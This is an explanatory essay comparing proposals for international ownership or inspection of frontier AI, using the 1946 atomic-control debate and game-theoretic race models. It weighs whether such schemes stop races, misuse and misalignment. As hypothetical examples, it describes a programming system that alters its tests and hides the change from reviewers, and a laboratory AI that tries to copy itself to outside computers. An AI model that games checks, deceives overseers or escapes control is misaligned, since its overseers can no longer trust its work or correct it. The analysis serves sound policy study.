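# Does international ownership of frontier AI prevent misalignment, or only races and misuse?

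## Ownership and inspection as ways to control a dangerous technology

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI that exists or is being trained at a given time. Private companies build most of it. People who fear that it could cause a catastrophe have proposed two broad ways for governments to control it together. Under international ownership, several states would jointly own and run its development. Under an inspection regime, many developers would keep building it, and outside inspectors would check that they follow shared rules. The United States faced the same choice in 1946, when it had to decide which approach to propose for atomic energy, and its advisers made a detailed case for ownership.

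### Races, misuse and misalignment

How well ownership or inspection works depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A race is a competition in which developers or states give up caution to avoid falling behind. Suppose a company plans six months of safety tests for a new system, hears that a rival will release one within weeks, and cuts the tests to a month. Both companies might have preferred the longer schedule, but either would have fallen behind by keeping to it alone.

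Misuse is when people, including governments, do serious harm with an AI system that obeys them. For example, an intelligence service might order its system to break into a neighbouring country's electricity grid and shut it down in winter.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or habits that its developers did not intend, whoever owns it. It can arise because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and the system may learn something other than what they meant to teach. Suppose a laboratory rewards a programming system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system may learn to alter the tests and hide the change from reviewers, since that earns the reward too. This does little harm in an exercise, but if the system runs a hospital's computers or helps to train the next AI system, the same habit could do great damage before anyone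 noticed. Racing also makes misalignment harder to catch, because a developer in a hurry has less time to notice the altered tests.

### The case against inspection alone

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the United Nations was setting up a commission to work out international control. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. A board of five consultants advised the committee. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

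In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the same proposal as nearly everyone at the time, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They tried to make such a system work but concluded unanimously that it could not provide security by itself.

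Their argument starts from the fact that producing atomic power and building a bomb require most of the same steps. For either purpose, a nation mines uranium, refines it, and then enriches it or runs it through a reactor that produces plutonium. A treaty that bans bombs but permits atomic power therefore lets each nation legally own most of what it needs to build a bomb. An inspector who finds a plutonium-producing reactor learns very little, because the reactor is legal. He has to find out what its owner intends to do with the plutonium, and the owner can change his mind after the visit.

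Rivalry makes this lawful material dangerous, because every government knows that its neighbours could switch to weapons and suspects they might. Even a government that signed the treaty in good faith therefore has a reason to prepare in secret. Barnard and colleagues called national rivalries "the heart of the difficulty". Better instruments would not have removed this fear, since the treaty itself permits the activity that causes it.

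The consultants also doubted that inspection was feasible. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One uranium enrichment plant alone would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank, see industrial secrets, and track where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also expected bribery, threats, and accusations of both, any of which could cause a diplomatic dispute.

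The consultants also thought that people who only inspected would soon fall behind people who built in technical knowledge. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used a great deal of power, but a plant could in principle be smaller and use less. A controlling agency would therefore have to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

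The consultants also argued that able people would not want the job. They said that looking for signs of bad faith gave inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They thought the work might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol. This is the weakest part of the case, because it rests on that comparison and on a remark about how well the young airlines had recruited, with no figures for either.

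### An authority that owns and develops

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Nations and private firms could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors, making radioactive materials for medicine and, in time, operating power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would treat so that it could not readily explode.

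Ownership changes what counts as a violation. Under inspection alone, a uranium mine is legal if its owner has peaceful purposes. Under the authority's monopoly, a nation breaks the treaty by opening a uranium mine for any purpose because, as the consultants put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Other states can therefore identify a violation without waiting to learn how the ore will be used.

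The authority would still carry out inspections, but on a smaller scale. Its staff would survey for ore, visit licensed reactors, and perhaps apply to the International Court for access to a suspicious site. Many of the inspectors would be engineers who developed the technology themselves. Unlike an outside inspector, the authority could also make diversion easier to detect by choosing reactor designs and even deciding which deposits to leave unmined. The drawback was that it would promote the same technology it policed, a dual role that the International Atomic Energy Agency later took on in a milder form.

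None of this would physically stop a determined government. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard at a plant could be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Lilienthal accepted the description of the scheme as only a warning device. The board estimated that a state would need about a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, giving other governments time to act.

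The scheme also depended on physics that the consultants believed they understood. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were scarce. These facts gave them what they called "firm anchor points" for a system of control. Some of their confidence was misplaced. Wu notes that by 1972 nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice, and prospectors had found uranium in unexpected places. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that denaturing of the kind the plan relied on is not technically possible. The consultants had also thought that people might never reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Despite such mistakes, the authority could still have known what to guard, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission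 bomb needs uranium or something made from it.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the end of the talks

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the authority and most of the reasoning behind it but loosened the ownership requirement. The authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. It would hold uranium and thorium under its "dominion", a vaguer word that left room for private mines. According to Wu, mining interests had lobbied Baruch against international ownership.

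Baruch's larger addition was a set of penalties for listed offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties. He warned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board had opposed the sanctions, apparently because they considered them unworkable. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto question probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war.

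The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months and pass national laws to punish violators. A committee would meanwhile study how to secure compliance, and the veto would stay.

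Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Gromyko proposed that the United States give up its bombs before any working system of control existed. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory to a survey of raw materials while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. Barnard and colleagues had already put raw materials first, and had assured American readers that the country would remain in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition.

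The Soviets objected to international ownership itself as well as to the timetable. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", arguing that the authority would meddle in the internal life of states. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also told a closed meeting in July that the importance of inspection was much exaggerated and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. Soviet diplomats later offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but with no inspectors permanently stationed in a country and almost no provision for hidden plants. Neither side proposed a strong inspection regime without ownership, so the negotiations never tested the alternative that the consultants had rejected.

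On 31 December 1946 the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The Council could not agree and sent the matter back. The commission produced two more reports, and in the last, in May 1948, it conceded an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve all three reports. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

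The Baruch Plan's failure is better evidence of how hard international ownership is to establish than of whether it would work. The leading country has to give up its lead, and its rival has to open its territory, before either can be sure of the other. Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as overdetermined, because mistrust was growing, the two powers' interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

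### Where the atomic analogy stops

AI would probably make that bargain harder to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that companies lead its development, knowledge of it is widely spread, and newcomers face lower barriers than they did with nuclear technology. Governments can also control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry. And a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas no such limit is in sight for AI. These differences affect whether governments could create an authority and enforce its monopoly, but they don't settle what the authority could achieve with that monopoly.

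Whether ownership and inspection can control a technology depends on where the danger comes from. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report was concerned with diversion, in which a government takes material whose physics is understood and puts it to a forbidden use. The report found no way to make the dangerous plants safe regardless of "the motivation of the operators", so it proposed that an international staff run them. Staff who answered to every nation would have no reason to hand plutonium to one of them, so the same reactor would be "far less dangerous" under their control. Plutonium has no aims that could interfere with this arrangement, and inspectors can weigh it to check whether any is missing.

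Changing who owns a misaligned AI system does not alter its aims or habits. If an international authority used the same method to train the programming system that learned to tamper with its tests, the system might well learn to tamper again, even with conscientious staff from fifty countries. The staff might catch the problem sooner if they had more time than a company in a race, but their loyalty to all nations would not correct it. The 1946 debate offers little guidance even on ordinary accidents. Wu observes that the safety and environmental effects of nuclear power received little attention in the United Nations at the time.

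The consultants wanted the authority to study atomic explosives because ignorance about such weapons was itself dangerous. This part of their reasoning also applies to frontier AI, because whoever has to judge it will need to understand it at first hand. But the authority's scientists would have started from physics that rested on "vast, interrelated experimental checks", and they would have known that a bomb was impossible without uranium. Nobody has found an equivalent ingredient for misalignment, one that an inspector could measure and whose absence would show that a system was safe.

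## Reading a proposal: who may build, who may look and who is bound

Proposals to control frontier AI often take their names from older institutions. There are plans for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The names are a poor guide to the contents. "CERN for AI" alone can mean a merger of the world's leading developers or a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them. Anyone who has to judge a proposal will learn more from five questions:

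- May anyone outside the project train frontier AI? If the members forbid it, the project is exclusive. If they allow it, the project is one more developer.
- Which states belong? A treaty binds only the states that join it, so it matters a great deal whether both the United States and China are members.
- Who does the technical work? It could be an international staff in a new laboratory, or the existing companies under contract.
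- What may outsiders see? Independent scientists and the public might get access to the models, to the research, or to nothing.
- What happens to states that stay out? Members can offer them benefits, cut off their supply of chips, or simply try to stay ahead of them.

The atomic authority that the American consultants designed in 1946 would have had the sole right to do the dangerous work, using its own engineers. The AI proposals differ from it, and from one another, on nearly every point.

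### Three proposals for ownership

The strictest proposal is Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most or all of the work that people do. Under the proposal, a single secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid anyone outside the consortium to use more than 10²⁴ calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on a training run.

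Computing power suits this purpose because it depends on chips, which are physical and fairly easy to detect. Cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run, so each member state could order them to refuse any job above the limit, and the members would check one another's enforcement. Over time they would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and withhold chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from states that refused to sign or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the members would have to keep lowering the limit, because as developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of computing produces a more capable system.

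Their first argument for a monopoly is that a system might become dangerous during training, before an auditor would usually examine it, so someone has to watch throughout and be able to stop it. This is a good reason to watch training, but inspectors stationed at several companies could do that too. Their argument about competition supports a monopoly better. They want researchers to replace today's systems, whose inner workings nobody understands well, with designs whose limits are known in advance. Such designs would probably be less capable for the same money, so in an open market they would lose to less safe systems. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, relies on a global cap on computing to let the consortium's researchers work without a race.

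MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and expand their abilities only after succeeding. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that little evidence so far supports the safer designs they have in mind. Any state could join and share in the benefits, such as new medicines. But very few people would see the work. The facility would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and those who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Even scientists from member states would receive research only after staff had vetted it. A government could therefore give up frontier development at home and be unable to see the work that replaced it.

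In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage proposes a "CERN for AI" that would grow out of the existing companies. Companies and governments would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for making systems more capable. Only then would they combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world, partly by distributing weaker versions of the system.

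The order is meant to avoid two dangers. If the companies pooled their best methods before securing them, a single thief could take everything. The most valuable thing to steal would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because whoever copies them has the system. If the companies pooled their computing power before agreeing on a safety plan, they would speed up development with no shared idea of when to slow down. Brundage expects the steps to overlap in practice.

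The project could begin with small commitments. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Pledges could also take effect only once enough others had signed. Brundage would like the United States to lead from the start. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, along with countries important to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes that every country will eventually take part and thinks the question of China "can't be postponed for too long".

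Outsiders would see far more of this project than of MAGIC. The weights would stay secret, but Brundage thinks that keeping the whole project secret would make rivals more suspicious and would weaken the project's security by shutting out criticism. Outside scientists could study the most capable models on site or through specially designed remote access. The public would have a say in how much risk to accept.

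Brundage's project is not strictly exclusive. Most smaller AI work would fall outside its scope, and competing with it at the frontier "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the coalition had got. Members would monitor rivals through surveillance and espionage, much as they do now, and rely on being far ahead. Brundage thinks pooling computing power could produce such a lead, because each frontier company has much less than half of the relevant total.

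The research organisation Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026 as unfinished work, with a draft treaty attached. The proposal takes Intelsat as its model. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would have a majority of the votes, with extra checks on major decisions.

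As outlined, the proposal would have members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty, however, would let a member train a system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the system was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Under the treaty, the project would own the most sensitive work and inspect other large training runs. The treaty's threshold is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. Both proposals allow the threshold to change, and it would probably have to change often.

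Under Forethought's draft proposal, a non-member that stopped frontier training and did not attack members would receive cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. One that refused would lose all trade related to AI. China could join but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept that. Taiwan is important to chipmaking, but Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join later. The draft requires extensive testing and very strong security, but it gives independent scientists no right to examine the models.

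### Exclusive projects, leading projects and catch-up laboratories

An exclusive project has a monopoly only where its members can enforce one. Suppose forty states sign the MAGIC treaty and China does not. Companies in those states must stop training above the limit, but the treaty does not bind Chinese developers. The race between companies inside the coalition ends, but the race with China may continue, and members can influence it only through chips, trade and threats. Their control over chips may not last. Brundage says China is rapidly building its own supply chain and might compete more directly within several years, though he calls this speculative. Forethought concedes that its coalition is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be, and that leaving China out could cause racing or conflict.

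A project without a ban can still reduce racing if it is far enough ahead. Its staff can spend an extra six months on tests without losing first place, even to a small rival that skips its own tests. Brundage expects this benefit from pooling. It lasts only as long as the lead does, and nobody can be sure how large the lead is if a rival works in secret.

A laboratory that starts from behind and forbids nothing offers neither benefit. But in European debates, "CERN for AI" often means roughly that, a publicly funded laboratory that would build models to compete with American and Chinese ones. The original CERN partly supports this usage, since its members built and jointly run expensive scientific instruments and never tried to stop anyone else from doing particle physics.

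Suppose European governments fund such a laboratory and it runs eighteen months behind the leading companies. Those companies set their schedules by watching one another, so they would have no reason to slow down for it. If it caught up, it would become another competitor. Its rules against misuse would cover only its own models, and a government that wanted an AI system for sabotage could use a more capable one from elsewhere. The laboratory's weights would be another target for thieves.

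The laboratory would do little more about misalignment. The leading companies would build each more dangerous generation of systems a year and a half before the laboratory did, however careful its staff were. Its safety research might still help the companies, which is the best argument for the laboratory on safety grounds, but that research would mostly concern weaker systems. Brundage describes a similar limit on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers outside the companies study openly available models that are somewhat behind the frontier.

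Such a laboratory may still be worth building for European industry or public science. It could also give inspectors the first-hand knowledge that the consultants of 1946 wanted them to have, since someone who has trained large models is more likely to notice what a company has left out of a report. But it would not give inspectors access to the leading companies, which would still require a treaty or a law.

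### Proposals to inspect many developers

The International Atomic Energy Agency issues nuclear safety standards, carries out inspections and coordinates help in emergencies, while national laws make its standards binding. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have both called for an equivalent for AI. In the usual version, states first agree on "red lines", meaning things no developer may build or do, and then create an agency to check that developers respect them. Advocates argue that the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research, and that founding an agency is easier than merging rival companies.

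Such an agency might inspect hardware, which could require physical access to data centres, or test models after developers have trained them. Hausenloy and colleagues describe both methods and treat such an agency as a possible complement to MAGIC. Inspectors in a data centre can count chips and estimate how large a training run those chips could support, but they learn little about how the resulting system behaves. Testing the finished model gives evidence about its behaviour, but only after training, when someone may already have copied the weights. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" therefore needs to specify when inspectors arrive as well as what they may examine.

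Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a standards body led by the United States and funded by the AI laboratories. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry pays for its own policing under government oversight. It would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

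Existing companies would do all the building under this plan. A US-led body could probably bind American developers quickly, but Chinese developers would be bound only once China accepted its rules or agreed to equivalent ones. Checking models before release also leaves a gap, because a company can use a new model internally for months, including to help build the next one, before releasing it. To deal with misalignment at that stage, the body would need authority over internal use as well.

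AI Futures' *AI 2040* goes much further while still leaving many developers in place. It is a detailed scenario with recommendations, called Plan A, from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, partly so governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they then make their systems more capable slowly and together.

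Plan A and Brundage's project rest on opposite views of whether one project should be far ahead. Brundage wants one project to have a large enough lead that it can be careful. AI Futures doubts that any winner of the present race would have much of a lead or would slow down alone. It also fears that if the winner did align its systems, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A therefore tries to prevent anyone from getting far ahead. Because a secret project could also use the published research, the plan needs strong verification. It also relies on what AI Futures calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. AI Futures recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

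The table compares the proposals on the points that most affect what they could achieve.

| Proposal | Who may build frontier AI | Who may look | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium alone | Its own vetted staff | Signatories; others face export controls |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | The joint project and, at least at first, its rivals | Outside scientists, under controlled access | Participants |
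| Intelsat for AGI | Contracted companies, and others with the project's approval | The project and its member governments | Members; others lose AI trade if they train frontier systems |
| Catch-up laboratory | Anyone | Depends on the laboratory | The laboratory alone |
| IAEA for AI | Existing developers, within red lines | International inspectors | States that sign |
| Hassabis's standards body | Existing companies | The body's examiners, before release | Developers in the US-led scheme |
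| Plan A | Dozens of companies, at a slow joint pace | Everyone, because research is public | The United States, China and other parties to the deal |

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the two leading AI powers had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to own anything jointly or to admit inspectors.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited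 China in May 2026.

In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the American and Chinese governments to slow AI development together. Both refused, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". On the day of his summit with Xi in the United States, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

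The next night the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether Beijing would have to report that a Chinese laboratory had caught one of its own systems trying to copy itself to outside computers.

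The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump seemed to change course, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

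Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The principle could reduce the danger of a weapon firing without a human decision if both governments kept to it. It would not stop an official from ordering an obedient system to do harm, and it does not cover what companies train.

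Official concern about misalignment has grown in China, at least in print. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The essay did not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

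This distance between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle for some proposals than for others. Plan A cannot begin without a deal between them, and MAGIC's ban would have a large gap if either stayed out. Brundage's and Forethought's projects would both start with the United States and its allies, which makes them easier to found, but the race with China could continue until China joined or agreed to stop.

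## Would ownership end races and misuse by states?

Supporters of international ownership most often argue that it would end the race, and even sceptics usually agree. A developer with no rivals cannot fall behind, so it can test for as long as it needs. A simple mathematical model supports this reasoning, but in that model much of the benefit comes only when the last rival is gone.

### How rivals push one another to cut safety

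*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

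A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Teams gain less by cutting corners when µ is large, because skill then mostly decides the race. When µ is small, recklessness can decide it.

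Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both start with safety at 0.9. If one team lowers its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. But its risk of disaster also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and neither team benefits from changing its safety level alone. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to total safety.

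For n teams in this state of ignorance, safety is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, so it falls as the number of teams or their enmity e rises.

A single team will win whatever it does, so lowering its safety only adds risk. It therefore chooses maximum safety (s = 1), and the chance of disaster is zero. This result depends on the model's assumption that enough care removes all risk, but some misalignment could remain after racing ends.

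Teams' behaviour also depends on what they know. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble, while strong teams expect to win without gambling. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the next team divided by e, again capped at 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster under the formulas when µ = 1.

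| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real value of µ, so only the pattern matters. Among bitter enemies, going from five teams to two reduces the risk much less than going from two to one. A merger can also hardly reduce the risk at all if it makes the remaining rivals more hostile. For example, five moderately hostile teams that know one another's capabilities run a 67 per cent risk, and so do two bitter enemies. Something similar could happen if two hostile blocs of states replaced companies that compete for customers.

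Fewer teams are safer in the model, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win when more teams compete. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. This is a weak argument for keeping many developers, since the risk is already low in such cases.

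Later models mostly strengthen the case for having fewer developers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the contest and let the loser's tests cause a disaster. States then choose even less safety, because a state's caution slows only itself but also protects its rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divided a fixed pool of resources among competing firms. With more firms, more of the pool went into speed and less into safety.

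When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

### When an international project has no rival

A real project resembles the single team only if every state capable of frontier development joins, the members forbid such development outside the project, and nobody does it in secret.

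Without a ban, the project is just another competitor, though it might still be useful. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public project can lead private firms to take more care, because they have less reason to hurry when a strong rival has committed to going slowly. This requires the firms to see the project as a serious contender and to believe its commitment.

A capable state outside the project is a bigger problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence or race. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. If both states think losing control of the AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than losing control, both race. In other conditions,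 each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

They also found an outcome they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state sees a small chance to overtake. An international project that excluded China could be in the leader's position. Its staff might spend a year on tests, but a disaster in a Chinese laboratory would still harm every member.

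An outsider is sometimes less dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if hostility is only moderate. Members may also be able to persuade an outsider to hold back by offering it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact even if no third party enforces it. Forethought's draft treaty similarly offers benefits to states that stop frontier training.

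Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a country can race against a rival that it only imagines. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb even though it had a single project. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, American scientists built the bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay while physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but they remained worried until after the first test.

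An international AI project would therefore need to convince its members that no secret rival exists. This is easier at present because frontier training requires large data centres, which are hard to hide. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that better chips and more efficient methods will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without such centres. Members could then find it harder each year to rule out a secret project, even if none existed.

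### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined a more limited case, in which the US government combines the leading Western developers, nearly all of them American, or shuts down all but one.

Western companies would race each other less. Forethought thinks the improvement might be modest, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams inside one project could still compete. Competition also has some safety benefits that a merger would remove. Rival companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products when customers can tell the difference.

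The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling computing power could extend the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. The American project might also suffer from bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas. China might try to slow it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when test results were bad.

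Forethought's best guess is that racing with China would intensify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that China was not yet in a race to AGI and that an American race might convince it to start one. If they were right, a merger intended to beat China to AGI could help prompt China to start racing.

The merger would also concentrate power. A single project would lack the strong reason that competing companies have to sell good systems widely and cheaply, so the rest of the world would probably have weaker AI relative to whoever controlled the project. The project would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought suggests some remedies, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a monopoly could reverse a policy of sharing and lose very little, because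 it would have no rivals to take its business.

Forethought guesses, with great uncertainty, that the merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions that governments could regulate separate companies reasonably well and that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who expects regulation to fail, or who thinks misalignment much more likely, could accept nearly all of the analysis and still favour the merger.

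### Stealing the weights

Theft could quickly undo a monopoly, because a ban on large training runs does not stop a state that copies the project's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that AI companies could not prevent theft by a determined state. Most experts placed the companies at level two or three on a commonly used five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would take the companies much longer than a few months.

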